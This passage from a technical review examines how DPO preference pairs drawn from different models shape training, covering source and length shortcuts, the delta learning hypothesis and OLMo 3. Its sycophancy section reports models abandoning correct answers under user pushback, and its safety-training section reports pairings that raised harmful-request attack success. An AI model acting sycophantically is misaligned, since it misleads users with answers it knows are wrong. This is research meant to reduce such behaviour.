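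That is probably too pessimistic. The model in those three runs had 35 billion parameters and a sparse design, in which only part of the network handles each token, and this may make it more sensitive to the seed. ThinkLogit-DPO makes one short pass over its pairs at a low learning rate, which should leave less room for runs to diverge. Repeating the training would take only four hours per run on four GPUs. Testing would take about 50 hours if the 320 completions, of about 4,250 tokens each, were generated one at a time at the 7.6 tokens per second that Zhang and colleagues measured for guided generation.

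### Do the two pair types complement each other?

Zhang and colleagues say the mixture led because it both corrects the strong model's errors (Type-2) and preserves its correct answers (Type-1).

The AMC23 scores suggest some interaction between the two types of pair. The mixture, which is about 22% Type-1 pairs, scored 63.7. If each type contributed in proportion to its share, the mixture would have scored about 56, the weighted average of 51.9 and 57.2.

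The result for Type-1 pairs alone fits the explanation less well. The strong model got 17 fewer completions right with a guide trained on these pairs than with no guide. A guide trained only to preserve the strong model's correct answers might achieve little, but it should not spoil many of them. A more direct test would be to count how many of the strong model's correct answers each guide spoils and how many of its errors each guide repairs. Zhang and colleagues report only totals, and two guides with the same total could differ greatly on these counts.

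Other differences between the training sets could also explain the pattern. When one model wrote every chosen answer in a set and the other wrote every rejected one, the weak model can tell them apart by source. Mixing pair types makes this cue less reliable. But the cue can't explain why training on single-source pairs gave a score below the baseline on AMC23, because both answers in those pairs come from the same model. The near-miss problem that Cai and colleagues describe is a better candidate for that result, since two solutions by the same model may be very similar.

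The sets also draw on different problems. If one model always solves a problem and the other never does, that problem supplies 25 pairs, all of one mixed type, whereas a problem can supply at most six weak single-source pairs. Versions trained on different kinds of pair therefore differ in the mix of maths problems they were trained on, as well as in the comparisons.

The amount of training may also differ. The weak single-source set had 10,000 pairs, like the mixture, but for the other two sets Zhang and colleagues report only the mixing weight, 0 or 1. If they applied those weights to the mixture's own 10,000 pairs, the Type-1 version learned from only about 2,200. Less training would normally leave a guide closer to where it started, so a ten-point fall would be even more surprising.

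Another possibility is that some versions did poorly because they needed a different guidance strength, the number that multiplies the correction before it goes into the strong model's scores. Zhang and colleagues tried several values on AMC23 itself, using the weak model with no extra training, and settled on 1. Accuracy was 62.2 at that strength, 36.6 at 0.5 and 41.9 at 1.5. DPO and SFT both change the weak model's scores, so they can change the size of the correction as well as its direction, but the ablation used a strength of 1 throughout.

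The limit of 8,192 tokens makes every comparison harder to interpret. The weak model alone scored 51.2 on AMC23 under this limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and measured 71.5, which is higher than any guided score in the ablation. If many errors are just unfinished solutions, a guide can raise the score by helping the strong model finish sooner, without improving its mathematics. On both AMC23 and AIME, the mixture produced solutions 2% to 4% shorter than either guidance with no extra training or weak single-source pairs. These differences are small, but five more finished solutions would be enough to account for the mixture's lead over the baseline on AMC23.

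A cleaner experiment would use only problems that each model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, since those can supply every pairing. Each training set could then include the same number of pairs from each problem. But this would exclude the problems on which the two models differ most, so the comparison would not measure any benefit that mixed pairs get from those problems.

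## What the weak model can learn besides correctness

DPO raises the probability of whatever features distinguish chosen completions from rejected ones. When the two completions come from different models, correctness is only one of those features. The weak model's solutions are much longer than the strong model's and are worded differently. On the problem about the cubic polynomial, the weak model opened with "Alright, so I have this problem here" and later broke off with "Wait", while the strong model put bold headings on its steps. A reader or a language model can tell the solutions apart from the first line, without checking any algebra, so the weak model may learn to distinguish chosen from rejected completions by style instead of correctness.

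If the training set contains only Type-2 pairs, the shortcut always works, because the chosen solution is always the long one in the weak model's style. Training can bring the loss close to zero by making such solutions more probable than short ones, even if the weak model learns no mathematics. If the set contains only Type-1 pairs, making the short solutions more probable works equally well.

### How far the source alone can lower the loss

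Mixing the two types weakens the shortcut but removes it only if the types are balanced. The calculation below uses Zhang and colleagues' published pair counts but does not appear in their paper.

Suppose that the weak model learns only to prefer its own kind of text, so that the implicit reward of every weak-model completion exceeds that of every strong-model completion by the same amount $m$. Each Type-2 pair then has a margin of $m$ and each Type-1 pair a margin of $-m$. If a share $q$ of the pairs are Type-2, the average loss is

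$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=q$, which gives $m=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The pool contains 43,209 Type-2 pairs and 11,974 Type-1 pairs, so $q=0.783$. The best margin is therefore $\ln(0.783/0.217)$, or about 1.28, which lowers the loss from 0.69 at $m=0$ to 0.52.

| Share of Type-2 pairs | Best source-only margin | Lowest source-only loss |
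|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 78.3% (the ThinkLogit pool) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 100% | no limit | approaches 0 |

At 50:50, the rule gives no advantage. In the earlier example of a more accurate strong model, nine in ten mixed pairs are Type-1, so the 90% row also applies there with the two types swapped.

Raising each token's probability by 0.25% is enough to give a 5,100-token solution a margin of 1.28.

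An unbalanced set rewards some preference for the more common source even in a model that can recognise correct solutions. Suppose that every correct completion earns an extra reward $c$, whichever model wrote it. Type-2 pairs then have a margin of $c+m$ and Type-1 pairs a margin of $c-m$. As $c$ grows, the best value of $m$ falls from 1.28 towards half that, 0.64.

An easy way to check whether a trained weak model relies on the source is to measure its accuracy separately on Type-1 and Type-2 pairs. The source-only rule ranks every Type-2 pair correctly and every Type-1 pair incorrectly, which gives an overall accuracy of 78% that could be mistaken for progress in mathematics.

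Of the two possible source preferences, the one for the strong model's style is probably more harmful. It would shorten the weak model's reasoning, which may be why the guide trained only on Type-1 pairs scored so low. The weak model already writes long solutions in its own style, so a stronger preference for them may have little effect on its output.

Some evidence also suggests that the length cue did not dominate the training on mixed pairs. If the weak model had mainly learned to prefer long text, its guidance should have made the strong model write longer solutions, but they were slightly shorter.

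### When the long answer is always the chosen one

In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used the length cue on purpose. Their method, ThinkPO, takes a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning and trains it with DPO to prefer long solutions to short ones. The long solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and the short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

In 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, both models reached the same final answer, so the correctness of that answer cannot distinguish the chosen solution from the rejected one. The other 2,000 pairs, in which the answers differed, add variety.

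Yang and colleagues tested three seven-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks. Solutions got longer on average in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 11, stayed the same in one and fell in three.

| Model before ThinkPO | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Change in length, by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned by Yang and colleagues | 55.3 | 57.4 | +11% to +36% |
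| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 55.8 | 58.3 | +1% to +25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.4 | 66.0 | +3% to +17% |

The accuracy gains are smaller than the paper's headline figure suggests. The "8.6%" for the first model is the mean of five relative changes, and most of it comes from a 33.5% rise on the 2024 AIME, where the model solved eight of the 30 problems instead of six. The model's average score rose by 2.1 points. The third model improved from 87.4% to 91.2% on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, but fell from 17 correct answers to 13 on the AIME. Neither AIME result is strong evidence, because the test has only 30 problems.

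ThinkPO therefore changed length more reliably than accuracy. That may be acceptable if the aim is longer reasoning, as it may well be for a model that stops too early. But the experiments did not include pairs of equal length, so they can't separate the accuracy gain due to extra length from the gain due to other qualities of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Greater length is also a poor sign of correctness when one model answers the same question several times. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the shortest, the longest and a random answer to each question. Choosing the shortest improved average accuracy on mathematics by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice, and by up to 34.5 points over the longest. These results exclude answers cut off at the length limit, so truncation does not explain the differences. One likely reason is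 that a model writes more when it is stuck.

Length can therefore also predict the label in pairs where both answers come from the weak model, but in those pairs the preferred answer tends to be the shorter one. The effect is probably stronger when unfinished solutions count as incorrect, as they did for Zhang and colleagues.

### A low loss with poor results

The source-only calculation shows that the loss could fall without the model learning anything useful. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in safety training, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests.

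They took six models with seven or eight billion parameters and fine-tuned them on general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on several sets of preference pairs, all built from the same 10,000 prompts. The sets differed in where the responses came from:

- In the self-generated set, the model under training wrote both responses, and a reward model (a separate model that scores responses) picked the best and the worst.
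- In three direct pairings, the rejected response came from the model under training. The chosen one came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model or from the responses that human annotators had preferred in the original dataset.
- In two pooled sets, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from either six or eleven models, including the one under training.
- The original pairs, with human labels, served as a baseline.

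To measure safety, Wang and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the responses. They counted an attack as successful if the response received the highest harm score. Attacks succeeded on 1% to 29% of requests for models trained on self-generated pairs, 3% to 45% for those trained on the pooled sets, and 30% to 69% for those trained on the direct pairings. Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for each of the six models. The choice of training set made little difference on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

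When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, but with self-generated pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, a simple model that draws a single boundary between two classes, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the trained model's almost perfectly, but when the pairs were self-generated, its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped.

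These results are good evidence that a low DPO loss can accompany bad behaviour, but weaker evidence that the source cue caused it. In the direct pairings, no one checked that the chosen response was the safer one. If the model being trained refused a harmful request and the preferred response from the original dataset partly complied, the pair trained the model to prefer the less safe response. The self-generated and pooled sets used a reward model to prevent this. Pairs with checked mathematical answers have far fewer such labelling errors, so the safety results may overstate the danger for them.

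Whether self-generated pairs beat pooled ones also depends on the measure. On a cruder test, which checks responses for stock refusal phrases, the eleven-model pool matched the self-generated pairs for one model and beat them for the other five.

Wang and colleagues also compared the classifier's loss with the attack success rate across all models and datasets. They concluded that models are safest when the chosen and rejected responses are moderately easy to separate. If the responses are too easy to separate, the model can learn a superficial pattern, and if they are too hard, the pairs may contain little information about safety. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their authors and labels, so an experiment that varied only separability might not give the same optimum.

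### A trait that no single pair displays

Length and formatting are visible in the text, but a difference between the two source models may also affect training when no single pair shows it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies one such difference, sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly, then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects.

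The study measured sycophancy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user replied with one of eleven challenges, such as "Are you sure?", none of which named an alternative answer. The sycophancy rate is the percentage of cases in which the model changed its answer to a wrong one.

Researchers began with OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Its sycophancy rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% afterwards. About half of its preference pairs paired a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the parameters. The larger Qwen model was also more sycophantic, at 13.6% compared with 0.6%.

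The pairs themselves looked harmless. Only 4% came from conversations with more than one turn, and just 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. An AI judge labelled 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen response in about one case in ten.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on new responses to the same prompts, each time with a different pair of source models from one family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates. They chose this measure because the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sources assign to a response.

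The clearest control keeps the same responses but swaps which ones are labelled chosen and rejected. The trained model's rate was 35% when Qwen3-32B's responses were chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's, but 0.6% when the labels were swapped, well below the starting rate of 12%. The table shows four pairs of source models, each with the labels both ways round. Its figures come from the paper's full results, which give 38.1% rather than 35% when Qwen3-32B's responses are chosen.

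| Chosen source (its rate) | Rejected source (its rate) | Rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
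| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

In every case, swapping the labels changed the result a great deal, so the direction of the preference matters. It is less clear whether the trained model picks up the sources' sycophancy. In the last two rows, the 14-billion-parameter model is slightly less sycophantic than the other source, yet choosing its responses doubled the trained model's rate of sycophancy. The result follows model size there, but it follows sycophancy in the OLMo rows, where the smaller model is the more sycophantic one. Something else that usually comes with size, such as a readiness to revise an answer, may account for part of the effect.

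Swapping the labels for the Qwen pair also damaged the model in other ways. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, partly because its answers became wordy and ran past a tight length limit.

Blank and colleagues could not find a small group of pairs responsible for the increase in sycophancy. They used the model's internal activations to identify the pairs that seemed to contribute most, but removing up to 60,000 of them did not reduce sycophancy. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, which suggests that the rejected responses contributed much of the effect.

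These results suggest a risk for mixed pairs, because the two models may differ in many habits that an answer checker doesn't test. If most of the chosen completions come from one model, DPO may strengthen that model's habits along with its mathematics. The effect was smaller with less data. After training on 10,000 randomly selected pairs, the size of the ThinkLogit-DPO training set, the sycophancy rate was 14.3%, less than two points above the start, compared with 31.1% after training on 75,000 pairs. ThinkLogit-DPO also draws its chosen completions from both models, which should weaken the effect further.

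### Whether opposite preferences conflict

Type-1 and Type-2 pairs favour opposite styles. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) argue in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that a similar mixture gives the model conflicting signals. Their solutions come from one model, not two, prompted to use eight strategies such as working backwards or checking each step. An AI judge gives each solution a score between 0 and 1.

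Suppose that strategy A gives the best solution to a problem, B a good one and C a bad one. Training on the pair A over B lowers the probability of B's solution, while training on B over C raises it. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the second pair wastes effort on ordering inferior strategies when the model only needs to learn to choose A. Of the $K(K-1)/2$ possible pairs of $K$ strategies, $K-1$ include the best one, so the share of useful pairs is $2/K$, or a quarter for eight strategies.

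"Conflicting" seems too strong. Both pairs are consistent with a single ranking, A over B over C, and DPO can satisfy both by giving B a reward between those of A and C. The more modest claim in the appendix is that the extra pairs can dilute the signal. With only two sources, there is no dilution either, because $2/K$ is 1.

Type-1 and Type-2 pairs conflict for a model that recognises only the source of an answer, but a model that recognises correct solutions can satisfy both. This conflict is useful because it makes the shortcut of relying on the source fail.

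Mohsin and colleagues propose training in two phases. The first compares the best strategy with each of the others, and the second compares solutions that use the same strategy, often an original and a repaired version. The first phase alone raised average accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.9 points on problems like those used in training. On one benchmark, DeepSeek's distilled eight-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% before either phase, 66.1% after the first and 69.8% after both.

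This would support adding same-source pairs if the second phase used them, but the paper's counts don't fit its description. The model wrote one original solution per strategy for each problem, so two originals in a pair must come from different strategies, and such pairs made up 74% of the second phase. The paper also lists pairings such as "numerical" with "step-by-step" among the most common in that phase. The improvement may therefore have come largely from the kind of pair the method was meant to avoid.

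### Ways to weaken the source cue

The most direct remedy is to use equal numbers of Type-1 and Type-2 pairs, or to weight the two types equally. By the calculation above, either change removes any gain from a fixed preference for one source. Zhang and colleagues did not test a balanced mixture, so its effect on their method is unknown.

Balancing the two types of pair overall still leaves a subtler shortcut. If the strong model tends to be right about geometry and the weak model about algebra, the weak model can predict the label from the topic and style together. Balancing within each problem would prevent this. The ten completions for the cubic polynomial give four Type-1 and nine Type-2 pairs, so a balanced sample would keep four of each. This would also mean dropping problems with only one type of pair. Balancing within each problem may be the wrong choice for a guide, because knowing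 which model's approach suits which kind of problem could help it decide when to intervene.

Wang and colleagues found little benefit from matching response lengths in pairs that set human-preferred responses against the model's own. The attack success rate was 51% with the original pairs, 49% when average lengths were made similar, 60% when formatting marks were removed, and 53% when only pairs with equally relevant responses to the prompt were kept. With 100 test requests, none of these changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. Matching average lengths also leaves length differences within individual pairs.

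For the two ThinkLogit models, matching the lengths of the two solutions in each pair would leave only the strong model's longest solutions and the weak model's shortest. These may be unusual in other ways, and words like "Wait" would still show which model wrote each solution. Adjusting the loss for length does not reliably solve the problem either. SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, raised sycophancy to 39.2% in experiments by Blank and colleagues.

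Adding single-source pairs would give the weak model comparisons that it cannot get right just by recognising which model wrote each answer. If these pairs made up half the training set and the other half kept the ThinkLogit proportions, the lowest loss achievable from source alone would rise from 0.52 to 0.61. The margin that achieves it would still be 1.28, because single-source pairs do not penalise a preference for either source. Zhang and colleagues tested weak single-source pairs only on their own.

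The best-tested remedy is to draw both chosen and rejected responses from many models and have a judge decide between them. Wang and colleagues found that such pools led to safer models than direct pairings did. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the half of its pairs that came from a pool of 23 models, its sycophancy rate was 21.1%, compared with 38.1% after training on the half with fixed sources. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the source cue, since the judge also changes the quality of the labels. In mathematics, the answer key could replace the judge, and adding a third or fourth model would make it harder to predict a solution's label from the model that wrote it.

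## Pairing by model strength without checking answers

Checking answers requires an answer key, which most requests to a language model don't have. Under a simpler rule that needs no key, a larger and a smaller model from the same family each answer a prompt once, and the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, even when it is wrong and the smaller model's is right. The rule relies on the larger model being better on average.

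In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the size rule against GPT-4o's judgement. For pairs of answers from Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, the two agreed 80.5% of the time. Using GPT-4o's labels instead did not improve training: the resulting model averaged 62.9 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the same model trained on the size rule's labels.

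### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues attribute this success to the quality gap between the two answers, which they call the delta. They propose that there are preference pairs with two properties:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the model under training can already write, so SFT on it harms the model or at best does nothing.
2. Training on the pair still lifts the model above the quality of the chosen answer.

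This claims only that such pairs exist, so it allows for other pairs with a quality gap that do harm.

In the simplest demonstration, "quality" means the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average.

| Training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
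| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the model's number of headings towards three. DPO on pairs where the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised the number to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so nothing in these pairs limited the model to three. This overshoot is useful if the difference is better reasoning, but if the chosen answers are also longer or more heavily formatted, training can overshoot on those features too.

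The effect on general quality is much smaller. Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed every answer from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining data. Its average on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training, 56.1 after SFT on the chosen answers, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs instead.

### Matching data from much stronger models

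A larger experiment compared the size rule with the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of models with an openly documented training recipe. Models with up to 72 billion parameters answered the 271,000 prompts in that data, and GPT-4o scored the answers, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had small models write both answers and used the size rule to label them.

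| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

Answers from the best pair of small models worked as well for training as the expensive judged data. Pairing by model strength also matched judged data for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen2.5 pairs and to 54.8 with its own judged dataset.

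The averages understate how strong the small sources were on some tasks. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the starting model, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the starting model's score. The improvement on MATH is therefore not evidence that a model can surpass its source. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, provides better evidence, because Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.7, slightly below the starting model, and the model trained on its answers reached 81.5. More than a third of the total gain from the best pair comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares chat answers and style may strongly affect the scores.

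### How large the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The average score after training rose with the gap between the two models' ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The gaps for the Tülu 3 data and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs are both larger than that, which may be why they performed alike.

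Two datasets made the model worse than before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is especially harmful when both sources are far better than the trained model, because good answers then become less likely. Training on pairs with chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved the model less than the gap between the two sources would predict, probably because the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 11.4 points worse than the starting model.

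Once the model supplying the chosen answers was about as good as the starting model, using a better one improved DPO's results little. SFT helped only when the model supplying the answers was stronger than the starting model, and the gain grew with that model's strength. But SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers still improved the starting model less than DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model.

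### OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) uses the size rule for both the reasoning and the chat versions of the model. For the reasoning version, the developers took 200,000 prompts and chose Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's. Too few models had openly available reasoning to form the varied pool of sources that a judge needs. The developers filtered the chosen answers for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models' identities, but left the rejected answers unfiltered because an incorrect one might make a useful contrast.

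DPO on these pairs raised the average score of a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 72.9, while supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5. DPO's gains were largest on difficult mathematics, with the AIME 2025 score rising from 58.8 to 66.3, but accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning, after which a model first trained with DPO averaged 74.1, compared with 71.9 for one trained without it, although these are single runs.

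This result only partly fits the first condition of the delta learning hypothesis. SFT on the chosen answers harmed the model, but Qwen3-32B scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model being trained. The developers suspect that its answers were worse than the data the model had already learned from. A model's benchmark score does not reliably predict whether SFT on its answers will help.

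For the chat version, the developers also tried using GPT-4.1 to judge answers from a pool of many models. They started from the OLMo 2 recipe, then upgraded the judge and the models that wrote the answers.

| Preference data for the chat version | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Better judge and better answer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
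| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |

The upgrade improved the chosen answers but did not raise the average score, probably because it improved the rejected answers as well. Making the rejected answers worse raised the average by two points. With the upgrade, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.2 to 47.5, but the score on a set of reasoning puzzles fell from 55.6 to 51.2.

In the end, the developers combined judged pairs with size-rule pairs, which worked better than either kind alone. Larger models write longer answers, so the chosen answers in size-rule pairs tended to be longer than the rejected ones. In a fifth of the unfiltered size-rule pairs, the difference was at least 564 tokens. For chat prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after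 reinforcement learning.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a classifier that answers yes or no. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. The right answer is yes when $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle \ge 0$, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed direction in $d$-dimensional space. The trained classifier $\theta_0$, the chosen source $\theta_c$ and the rejected source $\theta_r$ are also directions, and each applies the same test using its own direction instead of $\theta^*$. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and $\theta^*$. For example, a classifier whose direction is 36 degrees from $\theta^*$ is wrong on 36/180 of inputs, or 20%.

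Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the three angles, and all the directions have length one. The argument has four steps.

1. The loss is the log-probability of the rejected source's answer minus that of the chosen source's answer. It is zero when the two sources agree, so training uses only the inputs on which they disagree.
2. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves $\theta_0$ in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$.
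3. The part of this movement that points along $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen source is more accurate than the rejected one, even if both are less accurate than the trained classifier.
4. The rest of the movement comes from the two sources' errors. It does damage if it reinforces errors that the trained classifier already makes.

Training therefore helps if the useful part outweighs the damage. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of the three directions at right angles to $\theta^*$, which represent errors. The condition is

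$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle > 0.$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. If the sources' errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the second term is therefore close to zero and the condition usually holds. In Geng and colleagues' example, a classifier that is 80% accurate learns from sources that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of sources can improve it.

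Their formulas imply that, with unrelated errors, these two sources disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the better source is right in 61% of those cases. Although 39% of the useful labels are therefore wrong, the classifier still improves, but only from 80% to 80.2% accuracy at the best stopping point. Unlimited training would turn the classifier towards $\theta_c-\theta_r$ and leave it about 57% accurate, worse than either source. The theorem explains how weak sources can improve a better model, but it does not account for gains of six points on language benchmarks.

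### When the trained model is one of the two sources

In most of these experiments, a third model learns from two others, but in ThinkLogit-DPO the weak model wrote one answer in every pair it trained on. Its errors are therefore the same as one source's, and the argument about unrelated errors no longer applies. Geng and colleagues do not work out this case for the classifier, but it follows from their condition. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the trained classifier and the other source.

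If the trained classifier supplies the rejected answers, as in Type-1 pairs, the condition becomes $\alpha_c > \rho\,\alpha_0$. This always holds when the other source is more accurate than the classifier, and it can hold when that source is less accurate if its errors differ enough from the classifier's.

If the trained classifier supplies the chosen answers, as in Type-2 pairs, the condition becomes $\rho\,\alpha_0 > \alpha_r$. A classifier cannot improve by copying its own answers, so any improvement has to come from moving away from the other source, which can do harm because that source is partly right. For example, a trained classifier with 80% accuracy and another source with 60% accuracy would agree on about 58% of inputs if their errors were unrelated, and training would then make the classifier worse. Training helps only if they agree on more than about 62% of inputs, because they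 then share many errors and moving away mostly removes the extra errors of the worse source.

Geng and colleagues tested this arrangement with language models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed it fell to 63.2, and after SFT on its own answers it fell to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is in the expected direction but small compared with the gains of 2.1 to 6.2 points when Tülu-3-8B-SFT learned from two other models. The starting models differ, so the source of the answers may explain only part of the difference in gains.

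All of this assumes that the answers are unchecked. When there are only two possible answers, a checked pair with one correct and one incorrect answer identifies the correct one, so every update has a component in the direction of $\theta^*$. Checking therefore helps most when the model being trained supplies the chosen answers.

### How much correctness matters

Lee and colleagues also tested the size rule on mathematical reasoning. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on two sets of preference pairs, built from solutions to 16,500 problems. The first set paired correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones. The second paired chosen solutions from s1-7B with rejected ones from the smaller s1-3B, without checking whether any were correct. Both sets improved the model by a similar amount. SFT on the chosen solutions improved the model when they came from DeepSeek-R1 but made it worse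 when they came from s1-7B.

To test the effect of correctness itself, Lee and colleagues used Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems for every combination of correct and incorrect solutions. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1 on mathematics before training. It scored 73.0 when trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and 71.9 when both solutions in each pair were incorrect. Training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones still gave a small gain.

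Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to the gains but is not their main source, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning. The claim about correctness seems right for this model and these problems. The claim about reasoning is less secure, because choosing incorrect solutions over correct ones should usually mean choosing worse reasoning. Some of the gain may come from something all four datasets share, such as further practice with mathematical text. Chance may also play a part, since the best and worst combinations are only 1.1 points apart and, by Wang's rule for resampling error, a difference between two of these averages has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points.

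Better support comes from an experiment that took all the rejected solutions from s1-3B and the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, up to a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. An AI judge rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five aspects of reasoning. On one of these, how well each step followed from the last, the gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points as the chosen source got stronger. After training, Nemotron-8B's mathematics scores hardly changed, perhaps because it was already good at mathematics. Its science and programming scores rose steadily with the strength of the chosen source, although all the training problems were mathematical.

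Sometimes a deliberate error is more useful than a weak model's answer. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025) used each step of human-written solutions to GSM8K problems as a chosen continuation. The rejected continuation was either a smaller model's next step or the correct step with its digits replaced by random ones. They trained Falcon2-11B on each version.

| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K accuracy |
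|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.7 |
| None (SFT on the correct steps) | 55.4 |
| Gemma-2B | 53.7 |
| Llama-7B | 56.1 |
| Correct steps with random digits | 58.9 |

A weak model's next step may well be valid, so Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in those steps too. The altered steps still helped less than correct steps with random digits. A correct step and its randomised copy differ only in their numbers, so the trained model cannot tell them apart by style, whereas another model's step usually differs in wording too. With 1,319 test problems, the lead of random digits over Llama-7B is about two standard errors. The ranking also depends on the task. On a set of school science questions, Llama-7B's steps raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.1%, while random digits made no difference.

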